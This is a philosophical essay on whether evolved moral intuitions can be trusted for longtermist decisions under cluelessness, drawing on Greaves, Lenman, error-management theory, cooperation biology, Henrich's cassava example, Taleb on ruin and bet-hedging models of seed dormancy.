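# Can evolved moral intuitions guide choices about the far future?

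## What does it mean to trust a moral intuition about the far future?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter especially much morally. Many longtermists want to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. But nobody can trace an action's effects over thousands of years, and when the evidence runs out, people have only their moral intuitions. A moral intuition is a judgment that something is right, wrong, better or worse that a person does not infer from other judgments. Natural selection and cultural evolution helped shape these intuitions, and philosophers disagree about whether that history gives any reason to rely on them for questions about the far future.

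An invented case shows how two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about the far future. A government is considering a programme to prevent pandemics, with constant monitoring for new pathogens, clean-air systems in public buildings and large stockpiles of protective equipment, at a cost of 300 billion dollars over thirty years. Two advisers, Ines and Paul, have read the same studies and agree on how many lives the programme would probably save this century. They agree that those lives alone do not justify the price, because ordinary health spending would save more people for the money. They also agree that the programme would slightly lower the chance of a pandemic that ends the human species. The case for it therefore depends on whether it would be good for humanity to go on existing for thousands of years. Ines thinks it would be good on balance, and Paul thinks it would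 be bad.

Ines expects people to keep extending their concern to more kinds of beings, to give up the kinds of farming that make animals miserable, and mostly to have lives worth living. Paul, who has read the same history, points out that people have farmed more animals as they have grown richer, that settlers on other planets might take wild animals and their suffering along, and that a larger future could contain worse tyrannies. Neither denies the other's points. But Ines has no study to cite for giving the cruel futures so little weight rather than twice as much, and Paul has none for his view of how much happiness makes up for a given amount of agony. Both must also allow somehow for considerations that nobody has thought of yet. In each case they make a judgment call, an intuition used to weigh considerations when the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines it.

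The case follows a pattern that Buhler (2025) describes in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, in which two experts have considered every argument about existential risk and differ only in how they weigh the arguments. Buhler calls Ines's side "optimistic longtermism". A third adviser could decline to take either side, because a reason to doubt Ines is not by itself a reason to believe Paul.

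Ines's sense of being right is not enough reason to trust her intuition. Clavien and FitzGerald, in *The evolution of moral intuitions and their feeling of rightness*, propose that a moral intuition combines an evaluative mental state with a feeling of rightness, and Paul presumably has that feeling too. For this decision, trusting an intuition means treating it as evidence, which requires supposing that people who have it are right more often than a coin toss would be. Buhler asks how anyone could know that about judgment calls on the far future.

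The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, commenting under Buhler's post, replied that a general ban on judgment calls would lead to radical scepticism, since nobody can establish even that the external world exists without making some. That seems right, and it means that Ines has done nothing wrong merely by making a judgment call. But Buhler has a narrower worry, about where this particular judgment comes from and whether that source makes it reliable.

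### Risk and deep uncertainty

A roulette player faces risk, meaning that the player can list every outcome and give each a probability. Anyone who does the sums correctly gets the same answer. Ines and Paul are in a somewhat similar position when they estimate deaths in the next influenza pandemic, because records of earlier pandemics constrain their estimate, even if it is rough.

Their question about the next several thousand years puts them in deep uncertainty, in which one cannot list all the possible outcomes or cannot give them non-arbitrary probabilities. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, starts from the difficulty of finding non-arbitrary probabilities for far-future consequences. DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also titled *Cluelessness*, puts more stress on unawareness, which takes two forms. The first is that no one has thought of some outcomes. A landowner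 who opened a coal mine in 1700, for example, could not have listed a warmer climate among its possible effects. The second is that people can describe other outcomes only in outline. "Humanity settles other planets" covers futures too different from one another for a single value to fit them all.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, have argued that unawareness is just another lack of information, and that people can make trade-offs despite it, as they do under ordinary uncertainty. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are trading off. Greaves and MacAskill's argument has some force when a vague category has a track record. For example, an insurer can price "other losses" fairly well from what such losses cost in the past. Their argument has much less force for the value of a civilisation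 in the year 5000, because there is no such record.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no adequate grounds for judging whether one action's total consequences are better than, worse than or exactly as good as another's. The philosopher James Lenman turned it into an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument. A great many actions, including trivial ones, help determine who will be born. Each change in who is born has massive effects that nobody can trace, and the effects an agent can foresee are tiny by comparison. If rightness depends on actual consequences, almost nobody can tell whether they are acting rightly, and nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But people can tell that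 he did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Even a small act can change who is born. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The helper then reaches every later point on the walk at a slightly different time, and so delays or speeds up other people, who do the same to others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds very probably means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child grows up, makes different choices and has different descendants. Chappell's *The Cluelessness Objection* (2023) gives a grim example, in which a doctor centuries ago saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

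Such effects don't die away like ripples on a pond, as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested they would, because each new person's actions matter as much as anyone else's and the number of changed identities grows with each generation. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects don't fully cancel out either. If each remote effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the rest, the total's average distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. It is about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. This imbalance soon far exceeds the good of one safe crossing.

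Greaves grants that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will actually turn out better. She instead judges acts by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Helping might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking on might too, by an equally plausible story. If the chance is one in a billion either way, the possible dictator lowers the expected value of both acts by the same amount. The only remaining difference is that helping gets the old lady across the road, so helping has the higher expected value. This is simple cluelessness, in which the unknown effects are symmetrical and so don't affect the choice.

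Lenman had already objected that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, a rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Applied without restriction, the rule leads to contradictions. Someone about to see a book from an unfamiliar shelf could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of one half, or divide them into twenty colours and give red one twentieth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule is false. She holds that some restricted version must be true, since people rightly rely on one when judging an unexamined coin, and since the statistics of medical trials usually start from such an assumption. No one has yet stated the restriction precisely, so the defence rests on a strong intuition, about evidence rather than morality, that the restricted rule applies to the case of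 the old lady. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she thinks.

In Greaves's account, a choice between two actions involves complex cluelessness when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one would systematically tend to be substantially better, some reasons to think the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

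Her main example is a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets against malaria. At the time she wrote, the standard estimate of its value counted only the deaths averted among children under five. Saving those children also changes the size of the population, because they go on to have children and because parents respond when fewer children die. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad, and the effect could exceed the direct benefit. Indifference doesn't help here. In the old lady's case, a dictator could just as easily result from either choice, but the arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation rest on different facts and don't match in this way. Good reasoning also doesn't require 50 per cent confidence in a claim whenever the debate about it is inconclusive.

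Chappell argues that consequentialists can still act on visible goods, such as saving a child's life. Reasons that nobody can identify cannot guide anyone, so donors should stay with the visible good until a sceptic shows that another verdict is better. This is an attractive answer for bednets, but it does not help Ines and Paul, who have already agreed that the visible goods do not justify the programme's cost. If they set aside everything they cannot weigh, they reject the programme. To approve it on Ines's grounds, they have to weigh the far future, which they can do only by making judgment calls. This is why complex cluelessness makes intuition decisive. In simple cases, the possible far-future effects cancel out by symmetry, so the agent's hunches about the year 5000 play no part. In complex cases, two people can share every fact and argument and still reach opposite verdicts, solely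 because the considerations strike them differently.

People could also refuse to weigh the considerations at all. Greaves explores the idea that a clueless person should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, in which case there may be no fact about which option has the higher expected value. She is tentative about this, and notes that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children also meets her three conditions for cluelessness, yet most people make these choices without despair. DiGiovanni thinks the comparison fails because people can trust their intuitions when they understand well how their actions produce results and have a record of success in similar situations. Someone choosing a degree has at least a little of both, but nobody has a record of improving the next five thousand years.

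### What natural selection could have shaped

If the verdict depends on an intuition, it matters what produced that intuition. Natural selection occurs when organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variations, and some of those affect how many offspring an organism leaves. Variants that raise the number become more common. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type of organism, or of a variant that people pass on by learning. Because fitness is an expected value, a wary animal killed by lightning was no less fit than its surviving identical twin.

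An adaptation is a trait that evolved through natural selection because of its effects on fitness. A by-product is a trait that came along with an adaptation without being selected itself. The heart's pumping is an adaptation because it kept our ancestors alive, while the thumping sound it makes is a by-product. William FitzPatrick explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* that humans may have evolved a capacity for moral judgment because it helped groups to cooperate, or the capacity may be a by-product of general intelligence. Neither answer settles where particular moral judgments get their content. If the capacity is an adaptation, people might still work out what is right by reasoning, much as they do in physics. If it is a by-product, evolved emotions might still influence their conclusions. For example, a tendency to favour kin may lie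 behind the belief that family members have a special claim on us.

Cosmides and Tooby, in *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, hold that selection gave the mind many separate moral heuristics, or rules of thumb, each suited to a kind of situation that arose in bands of a few dozen people. Those bands never had to make choices about people thousands of years away. So if evolution explains Ines's feeling about the pandemic programme, the feeling is more plausibly a by-product of something else, perhaps attachment to children or dread of the group's destruction, than an adaptation for judging distant futures. Being a by-product wouldn't make the feeling wrong, since the ability to do calculus is presumably a by-product too, and it can still produce correct answers.

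People inherit moral intuitions through culture as well as genes. They pick up norms from parents, teachers and neighbours, and a norm can spread because others copy it, even if its followers don't have more children as a result. A celibate religious order, for example, can last for centuries by recruiting. Genes can also influence culture. FitzPatrick notes that evolved dispositions may have helped to form cultural practices such as "family first" norms, which then inform what individuals find obvious. An intuition about humanity's future could come from genes, culture or both.

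### Three things an intuition might track

A process is truth-tracking when it tends to produce a belief because the belief is true. If Ines's intuition does track something, it might be the survival of her own line (the relatives and descendants who share her genes or keep up her customs), the survival of humanity, or what is morally good. An action or outcome can easily serve one of these without serving the others. A family that hoards scarce vaccine in an epidemic improves its own chances of survival but reduces everyone else's. Humanity could last a million years under a regime that enslaves most people, but few would call that morally good.

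An account of how people came to judge as they do also doesn't show, by itself, whether they judge correctly. To make this point, FitzPatrick distinguishes two senses of "morality": the empirical sense, a set of human capacities and habits that scientists can explain, and the normative sense, how people ought to live. He also leaves open that some moral beliefs exist because people grasped a moral truth, and gives the belief in equal human dignity as a possible example, so Ines may have grasped a moral truth about the future.

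The evolutionary argument for trusting Ines has three steps: the lines of descent that remain are those whose members cared about lasting survival, their intuitions therefore favour humanity's survival, and humanity's survival is good. The argument works only if the survival of a line, the survival of humanity and moral goodness are closely related. If they are only loosely related, Ines's intuition could have served her ancestors well and still leave her no better placed than Paul to judge the programme.

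## What is the argument for trusting evolved intuitions?

The three-step version is too short to test properly. It leaves out why an old disposition should work in a new situation, and why a disposition that is only somewhat reliable should decide anything. A stronger version has five steps:

1. Natural selection and cultural evolution favoured dispositions that raised the chance of long-term survival, even at a short-term cost.
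2. Our moral intuitions include some of these dispositions.
3. What helps people survive tends to be good.
4. Today's choices are enough like past ones for these dispositions still to work.
5. When forecasts fail, a disposition with this record is a better guide than none.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims different people have made separately. It requires selection to have left people with a pull towards survival, but not to have picked out true moral beliefs. If survival is usually good, that pull will usually favour the right choice. The pull can be crude, as long as it is better than having no guide. Applied to the pandemic programme, the argument implies that Ines should give some weight to her sense that humanity ought to go on, because people with that sort of sense were more likely to leave successors than people without it.

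Still, all five steps have to hold. Someone who gave each step an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would be only about 33 per cent confident in all five.

Step 1 can be disputed even as a biological claim. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Flat Earthers on a Cruise*, evolution favours the present moment because survival once depended on seizing immediate opportunities, and this is why people lack true foresight and put off starting a diet. *On the limited policy relevance of evolutionary explanations* offers, as a supposition, a similar origin for present bias, the tendency to give short-term effects on one's own welfare much more weight than long-term ones. A defender of step 1 therefore needs a mechanism by which selection could have worked against this preference for the present. The best candidates are a bias towards false alarms that do little harm,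 the evolution of cooperation, and traditions that work although nobody knows why.

### Who has argued this way

The AI researcher Richard Ngo comes closest to stating the argument directly, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Ngo starts with someone who just wants their own life to go well. Ngo thinks this person should often follow instincts such as disgust at certain foods and anger at certain behaviour, even without knowing why they evolved. Even a thousand years ago, people could have trusted that some process had designed their bodies and minds to function well. Ngo then turns to someone who wants humanity's future to go well. That person has cooperative instincts, such as a pull towards honesty, and following them should help humanity to cooperate and avoid internal conflict.

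Ngo calls this "non-model-based decision-making", which means acting well without first predicting the consequences. His argument covers most of steps 2 and 5 but not step 1, since he never says that selection favoured the long term over the short. He adds that evolution isn't central to his point, because intuitions that people learn subconsciously would work just as well. Whether reasoning about one life also applies to the whole future of humanity is a separate dispute.

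Something close to step 3 appears in Chappell's exchange with Buhler. Buhler suggested that evolutionary pressure towards pro-natalist beliefs, roughly the belief that it is good for more people to exist, would be an unreliable source. Chappell answered that it isn't unreliable if those beliefs are broadly correct. Evolution also disposes people to judge that pain is bad, and that judgement is true. But Chappell doesn't base his own confidence on evolution. He thinks people should assess the question on its merits and treat explanations of where beliefs come from as a side issue.

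In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (2025), Buhler describes two versions of the argument and rejects both. In the first, people who judge correctly how to shape the future have an evolutionary advantage because their influence lasts. Buhler replies that this could explain why people are good at influencing the future, but not why they would be good at improving it. In the second, good judgment about the long term is a by-product of traits that selection favoured for other reasons. Buhler finds this dubious because what helps people survive and reproduce would have to correlate systematically with what makes their judgments about the far future correct, which he thinks would be a lucky coincidence.

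Step 3 is best understood as an attempt to explain that coincidence. If survival tends to be good, then a disposition that selection kept for its survival value will also tend to favour good outcomes, without any luck. The argument therefore depends heavily on step 3, which the biology in steps 1 and 2 does not help establish.

The argument isn't popular among people who reject cluelessness. In August 2026, Aldred and Tremlett announced in *Results* the winners of a competition that drew 76 essays critiquing a leading argument for cluelessness. As the judges describe them, the three winning essays rely on randomising between actions, letting one action be preferable to another by degrees, and asking what each affected person would have reason to want. None appeals to evolved intuitions.

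### Cheap false alarms and costly misses

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, who helped found evolutionary medicine, compares the body's defences to a smoke detector. A detector that goes off whenever someone burns toast is annoying, but most people prefer it to one that fails to go off in a real fire. Nesse argues that natural selection shaped responses such as fear, vomiting and fever in the same way, so they occur far more often than they are needed.

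Suppose a forager hears a rustle in the grass, caused by a leopard with probability *p* and otherwise by the wind. She can run or stay. Let *F* be how much worse off she is after a false alarm (running from the wind) than if she had stayed, and *M* how much worse off she is after a miss (staying when there is a leopard) than if she had run.

- If she runs, she makes a mistake only when there is no leopard, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*.
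- If she stays, she makes a mistake only when there is one, so her expected cost is *p* × *M*.

Running is better when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and so the rule is:

**act if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)**

Suppose a woman hears a rustle that might be a leopard. If a false alarm does her 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100, she should run whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance, running does 0.98 units of harm on average and staying does 2, so she should run even though there is probably no leopard. If every rustle carried a chance just above the threshold, she would run from the wind about a hundred times for each real leopard and still do better on average than a neighbour who stayed put. A long record of false alarms therefore does not prove that a disposition is defective.

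In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle extended this idea from bodily defences to judgments and called it error management. They argue that when one kind of mistake has been more harmful than another over a long stretch of evolution, selection favours a bias towards the less harmful mistake. For example, people tend to judge an approaching sound to be nearer than a receding one at the same distance, which gives them a little extra time to get out of the way.

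But the less harmful mistake is sometimes the bolder one, which explains the "optimist" in the paper's title. When trying and failing does little harm and missing a chance does a lot, the same logic produces overconfidence. One of the paper's examples is men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. So error management shows that evolved intuitions lean towards whichever mistake used to be less harmful, not that they are prudent in general.

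If Ines's alarm about extinction comes from this kind of bias, she has an answer to anyone who dismisses it because earlier predictions of doom were wrong. The rule also supports spending money to guard against improbable disasters when the loss would be large enough. If *M* is large enough, even the programme's 300 billion dollars could be a small loss by comparison if the alarm turned out to be false.

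The formula can't settle the disagreement between Ines and Paul, because they disagree about *M*, which is one of its inputs. In the forager's case, *M* is a loss of fitness, and nobody doubts that a leopard attack reduces fitness. In the case of the programme, *M* is the moral value of everything that humanity would lose by dying out. Paul expects the long future to be bad on balance, so for him *M* is negative and no value of *p* makes the expense worthwhile.

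The rule is also about action, not belief. The forager can run while correctly thinking that there is a 98 per cent chance that the grass is empty. Ines needs her intuition to do better than a coin toss, and an alarm that is wrong ninety-nine times in a hundred fails that test, even though it is worth acting on. At most, error management could justify acting on certain fears. It gives no reason to think that the feared thing is likely, and still less that the future would be good if people prevented it.

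### Cooperation

Many moral intuitions are about fairness, loyalty, gratitude and cheating, and biologists have a fairly good account of how selection could favour creatures that make sacrifices to help others. The account has three main parts, and in each, helping lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*.

A gene for helping can spread through kin selection because relatives are likely to carry copies of it. William Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the degree of relatedness, *b* is the recipient's reproductive gain and *c* is the helper's reproductive loss. If the loss is 1 and the gain is 3, selection favours helping a full sibling (½ × 3 = 1.5) but not a first cousin (⅛ × 3 = 0.375).

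Robert Trivers added reciprocity, in which I help you today and you help me later. In the simplest models, reciprocity can last when *wb* > *c*, where *w* is the chance that we will interact again. With the same values of *b* and *c*, *w* must be more than one in three. Reputation works similarly, but the help in return comes from third parties who have seen or heard how the helper behaves. The condition is then *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that others know the helper's record.

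Each of these can favour a short-term sacrifice. Meat sharing is probably the best example for step 1. In *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby (2019) point out that when foraging success depends more on luck than on effort, sharing food widely within a band pools risk. A hunter who gives away meat today can eat on days when he catches nothing. When success depends on effort, pooling is no longer worthwhile, and Cosmides and her colleagues expect intuitions about who ought to share to shift accordingly.

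None of this requires the helper to calculate. Ancestral mothers who loved their children had more surviving children than those who neglected them, as Cosmides and colleagues explain, but it is a mistake to say that mothers love their children because they want to spread their genes. Selection explains why mothers came to feel this love, which is what motivates them to care for their children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise separates biological altruism, which is about effects on fitness, from psychological altruism, which is about motives. This distinction helps a defender of Ines, because people who really care about others can also care about those who will never repay them, including people who are not yet born.

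If the biology is right, it supports some trust in these intuitions for the kinds of problems that shaped them. When someone feels that she ought to return a favour, or that a colleague who never does his share is taking advantage, she is probably responding to something that matters for sustaining cooperation. The biology also lends some support to Ngo's view that honesty helps groups avoid conflict.

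The argument gives much less support to a judgment about the year 5000. People who live then can't return a favour to anyone alive now, so *w* is zero. They also can't tell anyone alive now who helped them. Relatedness halves with each generation, so a descendant ten generations away shares only about a thousandth of a person's genes by descent, although there may be many such descendants. Reputation among the living could still favour some acts that benefit later generations. Someone who plants trees for her grandchildren's generation may look like a reliable partner, and her neighbours may treat her better for it. But this kind of selection favours whatever impresses the neighbours, whether or not it helps later generations.

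This creates a dilemma for the defender. If Ines's concern stays close to what selection rewarded, it covers relatives, partners and onlookers, and has little to do with distant generations. If it has spread to all future people, it may be admirable, but it no longer has the track record that step 5 relies on.

Evolved intuitions also seem to treat members of one's own group differently from outsiders. Cosmides and colleagues cite ethnographic evidence that killing a rival from another group commonly brings pride and praise, while killing a member of one's own group commonly brings shame and anger. In *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell describe a pessimistic view in which our evolved nature heavily favours "tribalistic" moralities and culture can do little to change this. Even a much weaker version of that view would be a problem here, because a programme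 that protects the whole species also protects every rival group, and an instinct for helping one's own side would not obviously lead people to support that.

Another difficulty is that Cosmides and colleagues think the mind contains many separate moral systems. Cues in the situation determine which system becomes active, and a system that gives useful answers in its own domain would give bad ones in another. The question whether humanity should last another five thousand years might therefore activate different systems depending on how it is presented. A speech about dying children might activate parental care, one about a foreign disease might activate hostility to outsiders, and one about taxpayers' money might activate resentment of free riders. If so, step 2 has to do more than claim that people have evolved moral intuitions. It has to identify the system that produces Ines's judgment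 and show that this system favoured survival.

### Traditions that work though nobody knows why

The most persuasive case for following a disposition that one can't justify may be in the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). It concerns cassava, a starchy root. Bitter varieties give good harvests and resist pests, partly because they contain compounds that release cyanide.

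Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon eat a great deal of bitter cassava and rarely suffer from it. The women who prepare it use a procedure that takes several days:

1. They scrape the roots and grate them.
2. They wash the pulp, which separates it into fibre, starch and liquid.
3. They boil the liquid, which then makes a safe drink.
4. They leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days.
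5. Only then do they bake and eat them.

Preparing cassava the traditional way takes up a large part of a woman's day, and most of the work looks pointless. Boiling alone gets rid of the bitter taste and prevents the quick symptoms of poisoning, such as vomiting and diarrhoea, so a clever cook who experimented would drop the other steps and save hours of labour. But boiled roots still contain enough cyanide to poison people slowly, and the damage, which includes goitre and nerve problems, can take years to appear. By then nobody is likely to connect it with a change in the cooking. In this case, a woman protects her family better by doing as her mother did than by reasoning from her own evidence.

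No one had to design the procedure. Families prepare food in slightly different ways, some differences happen to make people healthier, and others copy the families that seem to be doing well. Over many generations, the useful steps can build up without anybody understanding them. Henrich adds that the Portuguese took cassava from South America to West Africa in the early seventeenth century, but not the Tukanoan procedure or anything like it. Hundreds of years later, slow cyanide poisoning was still a serious health problem in parts of Africa.

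This example fits the five-step argument better than the leopard or shared-meat examples. The burden is immediate, the benefit comes years later, and nobody involved can forecast the result, yet the tradition leads people to the right choice. If Henrich is right, the example supports a presumption in favour of inherited restraints whose purpose is unclear, at least where many people have lived with them for a long time and conditions haven't changed much. One person's failure to see the point of a rule is weak evidence that it has none.

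However, customs can last for a long time without doing any good. Physicians bled their patients for about two thousand years, and Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries. A custom may spread because prestigious people follow it, or because neighbours punish anyone who stops. Scientists had to measure the cyanide to know that the cassava procedure works. Nobody has a comparable measurement of a moral tradition's effect on the far future.

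The feedback was also much better in the Amazon. Many households prepared cassava, their methods differed, and the consequences showed up within a lifetime. The same process could have tested attitudes to humanity's distant future only if many civilisations had held different attitudes, some had lasted for thousands of years because of theirs, and the others had copied the successful ones. But there is only one surviving human species to learn from, and it hasn't reached that future yet.

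Tradition may not even support Ines. Societies have old norms about providing for children, honouring ancestors and saving seed for the next planting, but none has an old norm of spending 300 billion dollars to improve the prospects of people thousands of years away when the same money would save more lives in ordinary hospitals. Someone who took Henrich's lesson seriously might well tell the government to look after the sick first, which is the decision Paul wants, though for different reasons.

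### Taleb on ruin

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb offers a more general reason to put survival first. He uses "ruin" to mean a loss from which one cannot recover. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he compares a hundred people who each gamble at a casino for one day with one person who gambles there for a hundred days. If the twenty-eighth person goes bust, the twenty-ninth can still play, but a lone gambler who goes bust on day 28 cannot play again. An average across many people can therefore be badly misleading about what will happen to one person over time.

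Small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. A gambler with a 1 per cent chance of ruin each day has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred days and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five hundred, however large the winnings on the other days. Taleb concludes that avoiding ruin has to come before other aims, and that the ruin of humanity is far worse than that of any individual. He also thinks that people should judge customs by whether those who follow them survive, not by whether the beliefs behind them are true, which fits the argument from cassava. How far selection itself favours avoiding ruin depends on the mathematics of growth under changing conditions.

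Unlike the other mechanisms, Taleb's point gives the defender a reason for anyone to care about survival, whatever else they value. Someone who wants more art, more knowledge or less suffering in the year 5000 will usually need people to be around to bring it about. Taleb's point also explains why it's a mistake to treat extinction as just a larger version of an ordinary loss.

Paul can accept nearly all of this. A gambler avoids ruin so that he can keep playing, and he wants to keep playing because he expects to enjoy the winnings. Future art and knowledge require survivors, but so do future tyrannies and farms that make animals miserable. One commenter on Buhler's evolutionary argument responded to this problem by saying that extinction closes off every option, while survival lets later people correct our mistakes. Buhler answered that keeping options open is good only if people will eventually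 use them to make things better overall, which is another judgment call.

If "before other aims" means before all of them, the principle is also impractical. Every policy carries some risk of ruin, and there is nearly always another way to reduce that risk slightly. A government that gave absolute priority to avoiding extinction would approve the pandemic programme, then a second one, and keep going until it had closed its hospitals to pay for a reduction too small to measure. Few people would find that intuitively right. A usable version of the principle needs some level of risk below which other aims can compete, and we can't work out what that level should be from the fact that our ancestors avoided ruin.

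## Does natural selection favour long-term survival over short-term gain?

Populations grow by multiplication, so biology has a rough counterpart to Taleb's gambler, who goes bust on day 28 and misses every later day. If each animal leaves two surviving offspring, 100 animals become 200 and then 400 (biologists often ignore sex in these models for simplicity). A bad generation shrinks everything that earlier good generations built up. A type that triples and then falls to a fifth of its size ends up with 60% of its original numbers.

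The ordinary average hides this. The average of 3 and 0.2 is 1.6, which looks like healthy growth. For growth that multiplies, the right average is the geometric mean: multiply the growth factors of *n* generations together and take the *n*th root. Geometric mean fitness is a type's average growth factor per generation, worked out in this way. If a type grows by a factor *a* with probability *p* and by a factor *b* otherwise, its geometric mean fitness is:

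**G = aᵖ × b¹⁻ᵖ**

Suppose a risky type and a safe type both live through ten good generations and ten bad ones.

| Type | Growth in a good generation | Growth in a bad generation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Final size, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | about 0.77 | 0.006 |
| Safe | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |

A thousand risky animals shrink to about six, while a thousand safe ones grow to about 6,700. The order of the good and bad generations makes no difference.

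The figure of 1.6 is the risky type's average growth factor per generation. If a coin toss decides whether each generation is good, the risky type's average size after twenty generations, taken over all possible histories, is about 12,000 times its original size. But more than a quarter of that average comes from a single history, twenty good generations in a row, which has about one chance in a million. The risky type outgrows the safe one only if at least thirteen of the twenty generations are good, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. Over a hundred generations, its chance of being ahead is below 1 per cent.

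This supports step 1 of the argument for trusting Ines, that selection favoured long-term survival even when it meant giving up short-term gain. The safe type gives up the chance to triple, yet it usually takes over in the end. But this happens only because bad generations occur. In each good generation, the ratio of risky to safe types nearly triples, and a future drought does nothing to slow that growth before it happens.

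### Seeds that wait

The classic real example is a desert annual, a plant that lives for one season and otherwise survives as seed. Dan Cohen modelled its germination in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). Each year, a seed can germinate, with a yield that depends on the weather, or lie dormant in the soil, where it may decay. If a fraction *g* of the seeds germinates, each germinating seed yields *Y* new seeds, and each dormant seed survives the year with probability *s*, the seed population is multiplied that year by *gY* + (1 − *g*)*s*.

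Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, *Y* is 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, and *s* is 0.9.

- If every seed germinates, the population grows tenfold in a wet year and disappears in a dry one. The arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 0.
- If none germinates, the population shrinks by a tenth every year.
- If 45 per cent germinate, the population grows about fivefold in a wet year and halves in a dry one. The arithmetic mean is only about 2.7, but the geometric mean is about 1.57, the highest that any fraction can give.

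Rees (1994) points out that a plant with no seed dormancy would have the highest arithmetic average growth but die out in the first year that reproduction failed. When each plant produces many seeds, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is roughly the probability of a good year.

Biologists call this bet-hedging, in which a trait reduces the variation in reproductive success but also lowers its average. The ecologist Lawrence Venable tested the idea with about two decades of records on ten species of annual plants in the Sonoran Desert. If dormancy is a hedge, species whose success varies more from year to year should germinate a smaller share of their seeds, and the Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks* explains that they do. Ten species is a small sample and the evidence is a correlation, but Cohen's model had predicted the pattern decades earlier. Selection can therefore produce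 a trait that gives up immediate reproduction for a benefit that comes only over a run of years.

Too much caution also fails, as the seeds that never germinate show. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, revisit a case with two habitats, one rich but risky and the other stable. In the risky habitat, the population is multiplied by 1.2 in two generations out of three and by 0.7 in the other. In the stable habitat it is multiplied by 0.98 every generation, so a type that keeps all its offspring there steadily dwindles. The most successful type puts roughly four-fifths of its offspring in the risky habitat.

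Okabe and colleagues' main result is that the type with the higher geometric mean fitness is not always the more likely to survive. They simulated declining populations that started with 100 individuals. A hedging type lost about a fifth of its numbers in every generation, while a specialist held steady in half of the generations and fell to 0.6 of its size in the others. The hedger had the higher geometric mean, 0.795 against 0.775, and was more likely to survive for about thirty generations, but the specialist was more likely to survive beyond about forty. This is because the hedger's steady decline leads reliably to extinction, whereas the specialist sometimes has a lucky run of generations without losses. The safest strategy can therefore depend on the length of time considered, although the differences were so small that they needed a million simulated histories to detect.

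### Shared and independent risks

Bet-hedging helps desert plants because a drought hits all the seedlings at once. Suppose that everyone in a large population has an equal chance of leaving two offspring or none. If each person's luck is independent, about half have two and half have none, so the population stays about the same size. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, compares this with a population in which everyone has the same luck. Its average size over all possible histories is also constant, but the first unlucky generation wipes it out, so the chance that anyone is left after ten generations is about one in a thousand.

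In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), the economist Arthur Robson found that a randomly varying environment selects for individuals who are less averse to independent risks than to risks the whole population shares. When risks are independent, selection favours whatever produces the most offspring on average, but when they are shared, it favours the highest geometric mean growth, which is equivalent to the highest average logarithm of growth.

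In the earlier example, if good and bad luck struck each risky animal separately, the risky type would multiply by about 1.6 every generation. After twenty generations it would have about 12,000 times its original numbers, while the safe type would have 6.7 times. So selection can favour quite reckless individuals, as long as their misfortunes don't coincide.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the difference between risks they face alone and risks they share with others. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes experiments in which subjects chose how many boxes to stack, up to fifty, and earned money for each box. A laser then fired at a random height, and anyone whose stack it hit earned nothing. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes, and subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. They took slightly less risk when the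 same shot also decided the earnings of thirty other people, even in a version where they chose only for themselves. This extra caution disappeared when the others tended to win as the subject lost, so a reluctance to gamble with other people's money doesn't explain it. But the effect was small, about the size of the measured difference between men and women. A laboratory result involving thirty other people also may not apply to risks shared by a whole species.

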